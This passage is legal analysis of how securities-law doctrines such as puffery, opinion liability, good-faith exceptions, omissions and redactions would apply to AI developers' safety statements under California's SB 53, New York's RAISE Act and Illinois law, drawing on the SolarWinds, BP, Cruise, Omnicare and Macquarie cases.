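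SolarWinds also argued that it had written the page for customers, not investors. Engelmayer replied that false statements on a public website can amount to securities fraud whatever audience the company intended. AI developers also publish their frameworks on their websites, so a developer with public shareholders could face a securities claim over the same sentence that a state Attorney General challenges.

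The case never reached trial. The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed on a settlement in principle, but on November 20 the SEC permanently dropped the case "in the exercise of its discretion", according to its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025). McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) points out that the joint filing does not explain what had changed since July. The dismissal did not overturn Engelmayer's ruling, which lawyers can still cite, but nobody has decided whether the security page was false.

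### BP before Deepwater Horizon

In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former Secretary of State, reported in January 2007 that BP had neglected "process safety", the prevention of disasters such as explosions and large leaks rather than slips and falls. The panel made ten recommendations, and over the next three years BP's executives repeatedly told investors that they were making good progress on them. On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, the Deepwater Horizon rig sank and more than four million barrels of oil escaped.

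Investors sued BP over 46 statements. Judge Keith Ellison dismissed the claims based on BP's statements about its "commitment to safety" and its wish to become a "world leader in process safety". Quoting another court, he called general statements of progress "too squishy, too untethered to anything measurable". Even detailed evidence about BP's drilling could not prove or disprove that the company was making "progress" of some kind.

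Ellison came to the opposite conclusion when BP's executives said they were making good progress on the Baker panel's recommendations. The recommendations gave investors something to measure BP against, and BP had cited them repeatedly while trying to repair its reputation. The recommendations did not have to be numerical. The first told executives to match their message about safety with their policies and actions, which is fairly loose, but Ellison thought it definite enough for the case to continue.

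The clearest claims were in BP's oil spill response plan, where BP stated that it and its contractors could recover about 491,721 barrels of oil a day. That capacity would have been far more than enough for the Macondo spill, but BP took 87 days to contain the leak. Its chief executive, Tony Hayward, later conceded that the company had been "making it up day to day". According to the investors, the wildlife expert BP named had also died several years before it filed the plan. Ellison let the investors continue to sue over these statements.

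Ellison was less receptive when investors pointed to accidents alone. They argued that BP's earlier accidents disproved its statement that it was lowering the risk of its operations. He replied that they had equated risk with falsity, since a company in a dangerous business can manage risk and still have accidents. By the same reasoning, a terrorist's misuse of a model would not by itself show that the developer had misdescribed its safeguards.

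Ellison (2013) considered BP's statements about its new safety management system in a second ruling, *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*. Hayward had written that the system governed "how every BP project, site, operation and facility is managed". But on rigs that BP hired from other companies, the owner's safety system applied. BP compared that system with its own and was supposed to fix any gaps. In early 2010, BP was working on seven wells in the Gulf, six of them with hired rigs, including the Deepwater Horizon.

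BP argued that its system did cover the hired rigs, because their owners had to meet an equivalent standard. Ellison thought investors could plausibly see this set of equivalent systems, most of them written by other companies, as inferior to the "single" system BP had described. He gave weight to BP's repeated use of words such as "all", "each" and "single", and found it plausible that nine of the thirteen statements about the system's scope were misleading. Some of those nine claims could still fail, because the investors also had to show that the speaker behind each statement had intended to mislead them or been severely reckless.

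The four statements he dismissed as too general show how uncertain the line is. Two were identical announcements that BP had begun to introduce the system "across all of BP's operations", which includes a word he had relied on elsewhere. Perhaps he thought that by saying it would "begin to implement" the system, BP was promising little about how it would work in each place. Still, a lawyer reviewing the announcements beforehand could not have predicted the result with much confidence.

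An AI developer could easily make a claim like Hayward's. Suppose it writes that it screens every use of its most capable model for attempts to make biological weapons. In fact, it screens its own app but leaves customers who run the model through a cloud provider to do their own screening. The word "every" may make the claim misleading, even if most of those customers screen well.

In another case, over oil spills from BP's pipelines, a federal appeals court let investors sue over BP's claim to follow environmental "best practices" but not over an executive's reference to "world class" leak detection, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Sends Warning on 10(b)(5) Consequences of Corporate Environmental Communication*. Both phrases sound like advertising, but one possible explanation for the different outcomes is that "best practices" implies a comparison with actual industry practices,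 while "world class" expresses only the speaker's high opinion.

### Cruise and "Level 4"

The investors who sued General Motors and Cruise after the 2023 accident also objected to Cruise's claims that its self-driving cars were "fully driverless" and had achieved "Level 4 autonomy". But people were involved in operating the cars, which the defendants did not dispute, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

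Cruise argued that "Level 4" and "fully driverless" meant the same thing. In March 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar disagreed. She let the claim about "Level 4" continue but dismissed the one about "fully driverless". As Pao and colleagues explain, "Level 4" comes from a published engineering standard for automated driving, so she could compare Cruise's statement with the standard's definition.

Pao and colleagues rightly conclude that a technical term can turn puffery into a testable claim. "Fully driverless" had a definite meaning, but investors' challenge to it failed because, on that meaning, the phrase was true. Kumar thought reasonable investors would understand it to mean that no safety driver sat in the car, and none did. Investors had more success with a remark by Cruise's chief executive that the cars operated with "the human out of the loop", because they could plausibly take it to mean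 that no human was involved at all.

This case is ongoing. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Kumar released General Motors and its executives from the case because they had not made the statements still at issue themselves. By June, the investors were asking her to let them sue as a class.

Whether a statement is puffery also depends on who is reading it. Experts attach precise meanings to words that casual readers skip over. If a developer reports that it ran an "uplift trial", a biologist may take it to mean that the company compared people who used the model with people who did not. If the company only asked the model some questions, the biologist has formed a false belief that a casual reader would not have. A court that uses the informed outsider as its reader will therefore dismiss fewer technical claims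 as puffery, even if that reader gives less weight to adjectives.

### Wording from AI frameworks

Statements from OpenAI and Anthropic show how the distinction would work in practice. The examples below paraphrase OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, and documents the two companies published with their model releases that year. These texts predate SB 53, and developers often revise such documents, so the examples illustrate wording and may not match either company's present commitments. Nothing suggests that any of the statements was false. This section compares only how easily someone could tell if they were.

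| Source | Statement, in paraphrase | Kind | What someone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | The company is committed to developing and deploying highly capable AI safely | General aspiration | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI's report on GPT-5 | One automated monitor looks for biological content and passes it to a second that examines it more closely | Present practice | Whether both monitors exist and work in that order |
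| Anthropic's announcement for Claude Opus 4 | The company has activated its Level 3 safety and security standards for this model | Present practice, using a defined term | Whether the measures the policy lists for Level 3 are in place |
| OpenAI's framework | A model with "High" capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment | Commitment tied to a capability level | Whether the model reached "High" and had safeguards; less clearly, whether they were sufficient |
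| Anthropic's policy | A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction needs Level 3 protections | Commitment tied to a capability level | Whether the company concluded that the model had this ability and applied the protections |

The first statement is very close to BP's "commitment to safety", and a court would almost certainly treat it as puffery. A company's claim that it had used a tenth of its computing power for safety research would be different, since its records would show whether it had.

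The descriptions of present practice are the easiest to test. An investigator could look at how OpenAI routed messages between the monitors, as the SEC looked at SolarWinds' passwords. The defined term in Anthropic's announcement works like "Level 4", except that Anthropic wrote the definition itself. The term should be just as binding, because readers have nowhere else to look for its meaning. A court should use the definition that was public when the company made the statement. Otherwise, the company could make a false claim true by editing its policy afterwards.

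Commitments tied to a capability level usually combine a definite requirement with a vague one. OpenAI's sentence requires safeguards to be in place before it deploys a "High" model, and deploying one with no safeguards at all would clearly break that commitment. But if the safeguards stop 95 percent of dangerous requests, whether they "sufficiently" minimize the risk is largely a matter of judgment, and the law treats statements of belief differently from statements of fact. A court should test the definite part and not dismiss the whole sentence because "sufficiently" is vague. Critics have accused OpenAI of failing to follow a commitment of this kind, but the company reads its wording differently.

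A commitment is not false just because the company later breaks it. A later statement that the company kept the commitment is a more direct target for enforcement, and the narrower ban on misdescribing compliance covers it. But if a framework promises only "appropriate" testing, a claim to have complied with it is nearly as hard to disprove as the framework itself.

### When the law requires the document

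A state could argue that the puffery defense should rarely apply to a document the law requires. People ignore boasts in advertisements because they know the seller chose to boast. A developer, however, publishes a framework because legislators wanted the public to learn how it manages catastrophic risk and to rely on that information, so it would be strange to hold that no reasonable person would.

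Ellison's first BP ruling partly supports this argument. The Baker panel had called for regular public reports on BP's progress, and Ellison took this as a sign that investors could use its recommendations as a measure. The comparison isn't exact, because the recommendations came from the panel, while the AI laws let developers choose most of their own standards.

The main argument on the other side rests on that freedom. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that criticized SB 53 for its lack of verification, also objects that the law does not require a company's commitments to be any good. In its view, a developer could say in effect that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. If the Legislature allows a company to promise that little, a court can hardly read a promise of strong protection into the words "appropriate measures".

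The BP case is similar. Investors said BP's safety system was less strict than those of Shell, Exxon Mobil and Chevron. Ellison answered that BP had never claimed its system was the same as theirs. Similarly, a developer that promises "appropriate" safeguards has not clearly promised to match its competitors' safeguards.

Both arguments are partly right, because the legal duty affects what readers infer from a vague sentence but can't supply facts the sentence leaves out. Suppose a developer says, "We apply robust security to our model weights." On a podcast, that is probably puffery. But SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to securing unreleased weights, so a reader who finds the sentence in the framework will reasonably infer that the developer has some security measures. If any employee could copy the weights without a password, a court should treat the sentence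 as false.

The same sentence is much harder to call false if the company has ordinary security that a determined government could defeat, because "robust" does not specify which attackers the company had in mind. SolarWinds was an easier case partly because the alleged gap was so wide. A company with 35 of 43 controls in place might have argued more convincingly that its security was "good".

### The incentive to be vague

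These rulings give companies a reason to write less precisely. Pao and colleagues advise clients to look for words such as "all", "every" and "fully" in what they tell investors. They also say plain, nontechnical language is safer in public statements, because courts are less likely to measure it against a formal definition. This advice is sensible for companies, but it could leave the public knowing less. For example, a developer could avoid the risk of publishing a wrong figure by claiming "strong safeguards" instead of "the safeguards stopped 99 percent of 10,000 dangerous requests".

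The duty to publish a compliant framework limits a large developer's ability to avoid liability for false statements by writing vaguely. The developer has to describe its approach to each of the ten required matters, including its capability thresholds. If it writes only that it "carefully considers all relevant risks", the Attorney General could argue that it has not described any thresholds. To establish that violation, the state would not have to prove that a statement was materially false, and the good-faith exception for such statements would not apply.

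How much this helps depends on how much detail the law requires. A court might accept a few general sentences under the looser wording in California and Illinois, but probably not in New York, which requires detail. A developer that wants to use one framework in all three states will have to meet New York's wording, so New York's RAISE Act may do more than California's SB 53 to make frameworks specific. The same pressure applies to transparency reports, because they must summarize risk assessments and "the results were satisfactory" barely does that.

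A developer can later replace a precise commitment with a vague one. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that a developer can drop a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy. If the change is material, the developer must also publish its justification, which researchers and journalists can then criticize. Illinois's auditors may also expose vague wording, since they will find it hard to judge whether a developer kept a promise to be "responsible".

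None of these duties requires a developer to describe anything in a blog post or an interview. An executive can still offer reassurance there without making a testable claim, as SolarWinds did on its podcasts.

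## Opinions, forecasts and the good-faith exception

Some of the most important statements in a safety report are judgments. Tests may show how often a model answered questions about pathogens correctly, but someone has to decide whether a model with that score could help a novice make a weapon. The developer will often report that decision as a belief, such as "We believe this model falls below our threshold for biological risk." If the belief proves wrong, the developer can reply that the statement was true because it really held that belief.

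Securities law accepts part of that defence. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes and accepted rebates from drug manufacturers. Before selling stock to the public, it filed a registration statement, the disclosure document the law requires for such a sale. In it, the company said it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued, alleging that Omnicare had taken kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the stock also sued.

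The funds did not accuse Omnicare of dishonesty, because the statute they relied on does not require proof of it. The Supreme Court rejected their argument that "we believe we are following the law" tells investors that the company is following the law. Justice Elena Kagan compared "the coffee is hot" with "I think the coffee is hot". A speaker who says the second admits that he may be mistaken, so the statement remains true even if the coffee is cold. But Kagan also explained three ways an opinion can break the law.

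### When "we believe" misleads

Suppose a developer's framework forbids it to release any model that would significantly help someone with basic biology training make a weapon, and the developer's transparency report says, "We believe the model falls below this threshold."

The developer may not believe the opinion it states. If the executive who approved the report had told the board that the model was probably over the threshold but that a delay would cost too much, a statement that the company believes the model is below the threshold misreports its belief. A company's belief is harder to identify when its staff disagree. If the executive sincerely thought the model was below the threshold and the head of biosecurity thought it was above, the opinion is probably sincere, though readers may still have needed to know about the disagreement.

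Under *Omnicare*, an insincere opinion that happens to be correct does not create liability. The Court reasoned that such a statement is unlikely to harm anyone and that lawsuits over a speaker's impure motives could be vexatious. Both reasons are weaker under the AI laws, because a developer that publishes a conclusion it does not believe has misled the public about how it manages risk, even if later tests support the conclusion, and because only an Attorney General can seek the penalties.

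An opinion can also contain a false statement of fact. The developer might write, "We believe the model is below the threshold because novices who used it for three weeks did no better than novices with a search engine." If the trial lasted three days, the words "we believe" do not protect the claim about its length. The state would still have to show that the difference was material. It probably could, since three days may be too short to find out whether a model helps with a long project.

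The hardest cases involve what the developer left out. Kagan reasoned that investors expect an opinion in a formal document to have a proper basis. A company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" may mislead them if it never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers said the opposite. By analogy, the developer's opinion would be misleading if its staff had asked the model only a few questions, or if the outside evaluators it hired had concluded the model was over the threshold.

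A company does not have to mention every fact that weighs against its opinion. In Kagan's example, one junior lawyer doubts that a practice is legal, but six senior colleagues approve it. Omitting the doubt would not make the company's opinion misleading, even if the junior lawyer turned out to be right. A developer could likewise leave out one engineer's doubts, but probably not those of the only virologist on the team. One of Omnicare's own lawyers had allegedly warned that a contract carried "a heightened risk" of liability. The justices sent the case back and told the lower courts to consider that lawyer's expertise, what else the company knew at the time, and the caveats it printed near its opinions.

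Readers also infer more from a precise opinion. "We believe the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 50,000 a year" suggests that someone calculated it. If the number was one employee's guess, the sentence is more misleading than "we believe the risk is low" would be.

Justice Antonin Scalia thought the majority had gone too far, arguing that people who rely on an expert's opinion also rely on the expert to decide how much investigation is enough. His approach would help AI developers a great deal, because experts disagree about how much testing a model needs. But the other justices who considered the point rejected his view, and the AI laws protect an honest statement only if it was also reasonable.

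The wording of the AI laws could be worse for developers than that of the securities statute. Kagan relied on the phrase "untrue statement of a material fact", and observed that a ban on all untrue statements would have included opinions. The AI laws ban a "materially false or misleading statement" and do not mention facts, so a state could argue that a mistaken opinion is false even if it is sincere. That argument fits poorly with her point about the coffee, and the good-faith exception would protect most careful opinions anyway.

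### What the exception covers

In all three states, the exception applies to both the ban on misstating catastrophic risk and the ban on misstating compliance with a framework. The California Legislature's text and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) apply it to the whole subdivision containing the two bans, and the Illinois General Assembly's text applies it to the whole subsection.

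The exception does not excuse other violations. All three states separately penalize a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. Suppose a developer skips a required review because of a scheduling error, then reports in good faith that it completed every review. It might escape a penalty for the report and still owe one for the missing review. It is uncertain how strong the case for the second penalty would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that it "remains legally unclear" what counts as violating a framework under SB 53.

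Good faith and reasonableness are both necessary. An employee who copies a test result from the wrong column may be honest, but publishing the figure without checking it may be unreasonable. Conversely, the evidence may seem to justify a claim even though the person making it privately knows of a flaw in the test. Good faith should also require more than literal truth, because a developer that words a true sentence to mislead readers is not acting honestly.

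A developer can therefore make a material error and still avoid liability. Suppose a fault in the grading software leads a developer to report that its safeguards stopped 99 percent of dangerous requests when they actually stopped 95 percent. That error is very probably material, but the exception may well apply if the developer had tested the software and had a second team check a sample of the results.

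Materiality depends on what would matter to the reader, while the good-faith exception depends on what the speaker believed and did. A court that confused the two might call a fivefold understatement immaterial because it was innocent. Another developer could then cite the ruling as authority that an understatement of that size is immaterial. The distinction also matters if the state sues under another statute, which may have no good-faith exception.

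### Who has to prove it

None of the three laws assigns the burden of proof. In its September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the exception in two ways. Staff wrote in the list of amendments that the bill exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but wrote in the bill summary that a "materially false or misleading statement" does not include such statements.

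If the good-faith exception is an exemption, the developer will probably have to prove that it applies, because in California each side ordinarily has to prove the facts essential to its own claim or defence. If the exception is instead part of the definition of a materially false or misleading statement, the state would have to prove that the developer was dishonest or unreasonable.

The text better supports the first reading. The exception is in its own paragraph, after the bans, and provides that the bans do "not apply" to certain statements, without redefining "materially false or misleading". The developer also has the test logs and emails that would show what it knew. A developer could answer that courts often read penalty statutes narrowly, and that legislators should have been explicit if they wanted companies to prove their innocence.

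The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose the employee who approved a false statement has left the company and nobody can find the records behind it. A developer with the burden would probably lose, since it would have to prove both good faith and reasonableness. If the state had the burden, it would need to disprove only one of them, but it might have no evidence on either. New York's original RAISE Act required the state to prove a knowing falsehood, but the developer may now have to prove that it was honest and reasonable.

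### Facts, opinions and forecasts

For opinions, the exception and *Omnicare* often lead to the same result. A developer that has the basis readers would expect has not misled them and does not need the exception, while one that lacks that basis will usually find it hard to show that its statement was reasonable. The exception matters more for plain statements of fact. In another of Kagan's examples, a chief executive says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, unaware that a competitor released a better one last month. Her statement is untrue under the securities statute in *Omnicare*, however innocent the mistake. The AI laws could excuse a similar mistake if the developer had checked properly.

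Federal law protects forecasts differently. In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress created a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, such as revenue forecasts and business plans. Investors cannot win a private suit over a forecast if the company identified it as one and attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They also lose if they cannot prove that the company actually knew the forecast was false or misleading. Several federal appeals courts treat either condition as sufficient, so meaningful warnings can protect even a forecast the company did not believe.

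| | Securities statute in *Omnicare* | Good-faith exception | Federal safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful but mistaken statement of present fact | Untrue | Excused | Not covered |
| Honest opinion without a proper basis | Can be misleading | Probably not excused | Not covered, unless it is a forecast |
| Honest but careless forecast | Can be misleading | Not excused | Protected in private suits |
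| Forecast the company knows is false | Untrue | Not excused | Protected in private suits if it has meaningful warnings, according to several appeals courts |

The AI laws have no safe harbor of this kind. If a developer writes "We expect outside evaluators to test our next model before release", the expectation has to be honest and reasonable. Warnings help only if they change what a reader would understand. A note that the evaluators have not yet agreed to test the model would help a great deal, but a standard paragraph saying that the future is uncertain would not. Developers have little basis for asking a court to borrow the federal rule, because it does not apply when the government sues, and only state governments can seek penalties under the AI laws.

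A failed forecast, like a broken commitment, was not necessarily false when it was made. If the developer intended to hire the evaluators and later changed its mind, its original statement may have been accurate, but if it never intended to hire them, it misstated its plans.

### Reasonable by what standard

It is hard to say which safety statements are reasonable when experts disagree about the tests. SB 53 does not settle this, because it leaves developers to design their own risk assessments. Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen the system of people and organisations that evaluate models.

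The U.S. Supreme Court has said that investors consider an industry's customs when they read an opinion, and in some circumstances may accept consistent industry practice as a sufficient basis for it. A developer that ran the same tests as its competitors could therefore argue that its conclusion was reasonable. But only a few companies train frontier models, and they might all be using a poor test. In a 1932 negligence case about tugboats without working radios, a federal appeals court held that an entire industry can fall short of reasonable care.

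A court would do better to compare the strength of the claim with the strength of the evidence. The exception requires the statement to be reasonable, but it doesn't require the tests to be good. Suppose a model does badly on two automated quizzes about pathogens, and biologists disagree about whether the quizzes predict what a person could do in a laboratory. The developer could not reasonably write, "This model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon." "We believe the model falls below our threshold" is more defensible, particularly if the developer explains that the belief rests on two quizzes. Reporting the scores and the disagreement about what they mean would be safer still.

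This approach lets a developer with weak tests avoid liability by describing them modestly. That may be unsatisfying, but it suits a law that mainly requires companies to be honest about their safety practices and lets them choose what those practices are. However, a developer whose framework promises a laboratory trial before any decision about the threshold cannot rely on two quizzes, say it followed the framework, and then defend that claim by arguing that the science is unsettled.

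### When the facts change later

A court should judge a statement by what the developer knew, or reasonably should have known, when it made the statement. The exception uses the past tense, covering a statement that "was" reasonable, and under *Omnicare* a court likewise looks at the information a company had at the time. If a developer publishes the 99 percent figure in January and discovers the software fault in March, the discovery does not make the January statement a violation.

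The harder problem is that the January report will still be online in April. Under the bans, a developer shall not "make" a materially false or misleading statement. On the most natural reading, a developer makes a statement when it publishes the statement, and doesn't make it again every day the page stays up.

Other parts of the New York and Illinois laws support this reading. Both states can charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in the disclosure statement that lists its owners, offices and contacts. Their legislators knew how to penalize a failure to correct but did not do so for safety statements. Both laws also say only that a developer "may" amend an incident report when it learns more. The inference is not conclusive, because the daily penalty belongs to a separate registration scheme, but it weakens the case for reading a general duty to correct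 old statements into the bans.

The developer loses this protection if it repeats the claim. If a salesperson quotes the 99 percent figure in April, the company has made a new statement. The salesperson may not have known about the fault, but the statement is hard to call reasonable when the company knew the figure was wrong and did not tell its sales staff. Publishing a revised framework that contains an old error would probably count as a new statement too.

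A state would have a better argument that a developer is still making a statement if it appears on a page describing the company's current practices rather than in a dated transparency report. Readers will understand the report as an account of what the developer knew at the time, whereas "We screen every request" on a current-practices page seems to be about today. The argument is stronger if the developer regularly edits the page and has left the sentence in.

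### Is it safer to say nothing?

Soon after SB 53 became law, readers of an early summary objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, since a company that says nothing about it in an interview can't say anything false. One reader thought the problem would be worst for views that go against prevailing opinion, as some early warnings about COVID-19 did.

The objection is stronger because the bans also cover statements that exaggerate the risk. Suppose a company's chief scientist says on a podcast that its next model could help terrorists kill thousands of people, and later tests suggest it could not. Attorneys general will probably care more about false reassurance than false alarm, but the text of the laws treats both the same.

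Omnicare made a similar argument about opinions, and the Court answered that companies have strong economic reasons to keep talking because they want to make sales. That answer is good for reassuring statements but much weaker for warnings, since few companies expect to gain customers by describing how their product might kill many people.

The good-faith exception is a better answer. If the chief scientist sincerely believed the warning and had reasonable grounds for it, the company is not liable. She can make this easier to prove by explaining what the warning is based on and how unsure she is. But the company may have to pay lawyers and hand over internal emails before a court decides that the exception applies. Until it is clear what "reasonable" means here, a cautious lawyer may still advise her to avoid the subject.

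Supporters of the law can also reply that large developers cannot stay silent, because they must publish frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. These duties do not cover podcasts and blog posts, where a scientist might raise a concern before anyone has formally assessed it. They also do not require smaller frontier developers to publish risk assessments, but those companies have less reason to fear the bans because the penalty sections apply only to large developers.

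The materiality requirement protects speakers from penalties for trivial errors, and a remark as vague as "I worry about this technology" is unlikely to be actionable. But the requirement gives the least protection to specific warnings about serious dangers, the warnings the public most needs to hear.

The objection therefore holds for voluntary warnings, though the effect may be small. Companies already had commercial and legal reasons to avoid frightening people, and the small penalties add little to those reasons. The objection is much weaker for the documents the laws require, because staying silent would also violate the law.

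That reply depends on courts upholding the duty to publish. In xAI's challenge to California's separate law on training data, the judge concluded that the law probably did not violate the First Amendment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. But the research group LawAI reports that he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on that issue. In a July article for the news service MLex, Swift (2026) described the case as the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court.

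Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could affect the disclosure rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act. The company's free-speech argument is about being forced to speak, not about being penalized for false statements. A court could accept it and strike down the duty to publish, but leave the bans on false statements in place. Large developers could then avoid liability under the bans by saying nothing about catastrophic risk.

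## Omissions, redactions and corrections made elsewhere

A developer may violate the bans on false or misleading statements by disclosing only part of what it knows about catastrophic risk, even though saying nothing might not violate them. Suppose a company ran six tests of whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The model scored below the company's limit on five automated quizzes. In the sixth test, a laboratory trial, novices who used the model did far better than novices who didn't. The company's transparency report says, "The model scored below our limit on five automated biology tests." That is true, but most readers will conclude that the testing found nothing alarming.

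### Silence and half-truths

The leading case on this distinction is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored bulk liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains about 3 percent sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped the sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5 percent by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil had declined. Its share price then fell 41 percent.

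Moab Partners, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud. Another regulation requires companies to report known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue or income. A federal appeals court held that breaking that regulation could be enough to support a fraud claim, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The part of Rule 10b-5 that Moab relied on forbids untrue statements, and omissions that make the "statements made" misleading, so an investor must first identify a statement. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

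Moab and the federal government argued that investors know companies must report such trends, so they take silence to mean there are none. The Court replied that this argument would give the words "statements made" in the rule no effect. It also pointed to a different securities statute that expressly penalizes leaving out a material fact "required to be stated".

The AI laws' bans contain no phrase like that. They forbid a misleading "statement", so a state court that followed *Macquarie* would require the Attorney General to identify something the developer said. The sentence about five tests would meet that requirement. If the report did not mention biology, the Attorney General would have a much weaker case under the bans.

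Silence can sometimes mislead. The U.S. Supreme Court defined a pure omission as saying nothing in circumstances that give the silence no "special significance". If the company publishes a table headed "Results of all our catastrophic-risk tests" but leaves out the laboratory trial, the table is a half-truth because its heading implies that every test is included.

The law firm Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split* notes that the justices declined to explain what counts as a "statement made" or when a half-truth is misleading. A sensible test is whether the missing fact changes what the statement leads readers to believe about its own subject. The laboratory trial meets this test because the company was describing the model's biological risk, whereas the result of an unrelated evaluation of the model's hacking ability does not, even if it is alarming.

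### When the law requires the missing item

The company may have broken its duty to summarize its risk assessments and their results by leaving out the laboratory trial, whether or not the omission misled readers. The Illinois General Assembly lists failing to publish "a compliant document" and making a misleading statement as separate violations.

This makes it less important to read "misleading" broadly enough to cover silence. In *Macquarie*, the justices noted that the SEC could still enforce its own reporting rules. Here the same Attorney General enforces both the duty to publish and the bans, and can choose whichever fits the facts.

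However, the duty to publish calls for a summary, so a company that ran 200 tests need not list them all. If one were missing, a court would have to decide whether the report still gave a fair account of the results without it. That is close to asking whether the test was material, even though the duty to publish does not use the word. Omitting one of five quizzes with similar results would be ordinary condensing, but omitting the only test that suggested danger would not.

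Another gap is that California requires summaries only of assessments conducted "pursuant to" the developer's framework. The company might argue that the report could omit the laboratory trial because its research team ran it out of scientific interest. If a court accepted that, the report might contain every required summary and still be misleading. Readers cannot tell which tests the company ran under its framework, so they would draw the same false conclusion from the sentence about the five quizzes.

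### Whether the truth reached the reader

If the company had described the laboratory trial elsewhere and readers already knew the accurate fact, the misleading sentence might have made little difference to the total mix of information. Under the "truth on the market" defence in securities law, a company can escape liability for a misleading statement if investors already knew the truth from other sources.

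In a 1989 case about Apple's Lisa computer, a federal appeals court rejected most of the investors' claims because at least twenty articles had stressed the computer's risks. But the court required the truth to reach the public with enough "intensity and credibility" to counterbalance the company's one-sided account. Apple had said that the Lisa's new disk drive had undergone extensive testing, although internal tests had indicated that it was slow and unreliable. The press had not reported those problems, so the court let the claim about the drive continue.

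The doctrine makes sense for widely traded shares because a few professional investors can move the price. If they read an obscure filing and sell, the price falls for everyone, including people who have never heard of the filing. Safety reports have no comparable mechanism, so when three biologists learn about the laboratory trial, a journalist or legislator reading the report knows no more than before.

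Under the opposing doctrine of "buried facts", a disclosure may not count if the company hid it in a long document or scattered it in pieces, so that a reasonable reader would miss its significance. Courts have applied the doctrine to proxy statements, which shareholders have to read for themselves, so it does not depend on a market price. It fits safety documents awkwardly because they are technical throughout, and an appendix on page 190 may be where a specialist would look. A reader can also have an AI model search the whole document in seconds, and the Illinois General Assembly requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". But a search mainly helps people who know what they are looking for, and someone who has read about five successful quizzes has little reason to search for a sixth test.

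A court could first ask whether the laboratory trial was public when the report came out, and then how easy the account of it was to find. SB 53 requires developers to publish transparency reports "clearly and conspicuously", which suggests that a fact needed to correct a report should also be easy to find. The reader must also be able to understand the account. A biologist would understand from "Protocol completion 61% vs. 24%" that the model helped, but many informed readers would need a sentence of explanation.

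Finally, the truth has to be stated forcefully enough to offset the misleading sentence. A remark that "some results were mixed" is too vague to do that. Readers may also discount an outsider's accusation if the company denies it, because they know that only the company has the full records.

| Where the result of the laboratory trial appeared | Does it offset the sentence about five quizzes? |
|---|---|
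| The next sentence of the report | Yes |
| An appendix, in plain language, with a pointer from the main text | Probably |
| An appendix, as unexplained statistics | Probably not |
| An outside researcher's blog, which the company disputed | Probably not |
| Wide press coverage before release, which the company confirmed | Probably |

### Redactions

The company may have a good reason to withhold the laboratory trial, since a full account could show readers how to get the same help from the model. All three laws let developers redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The wording in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* is nearly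 identical to California's.

The laws do not permit redactions made to avoid embarrassment, and commercially sensitive information is not always a trade secret. In a pilot risk report published before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic (2025) redacted some text because it was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". That was a reasonable balance for a voluntary report, but the laws are stricter and allow only necessary redactions.

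The bans on misleading statements still apply when a company is permitted to redact. A court should read the remaining text together with the company's description of what it removed. If the company blacked out the trial and wrote "One laboratory trial: results withheld for public safety", readers would know that they had not seen all the evidence, and the sentence about five quizzes would probably not mislead them. That sentence probably would mislead them if the company described the missing text as "methodological details".

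The report's conclusion would be false if it said "no test raised concerns", even if the company had a good reason for hiding the test that did. The company could leave out the conclusion, or say that one test raised concerns that the company could not describe.

A visible redaction is only as useful a warning as its description of what was removed, though a developer could argue that any visible redaction warns readers not to rely on the rest. For example, the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has an entry that reads "[Appendix redacted]". From that entry alone, a reader learns that an appendix is missing but not what it was about.

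Sometimes a developer can't describe a redaction informatively without giving away the secret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, met this problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers advance faster. Some of those redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret. The AI laws permit a vaguer description in such cases. A developer that uses one should also make weaker claims in the surrounding text, because readers can't tell how much to discount those claims.

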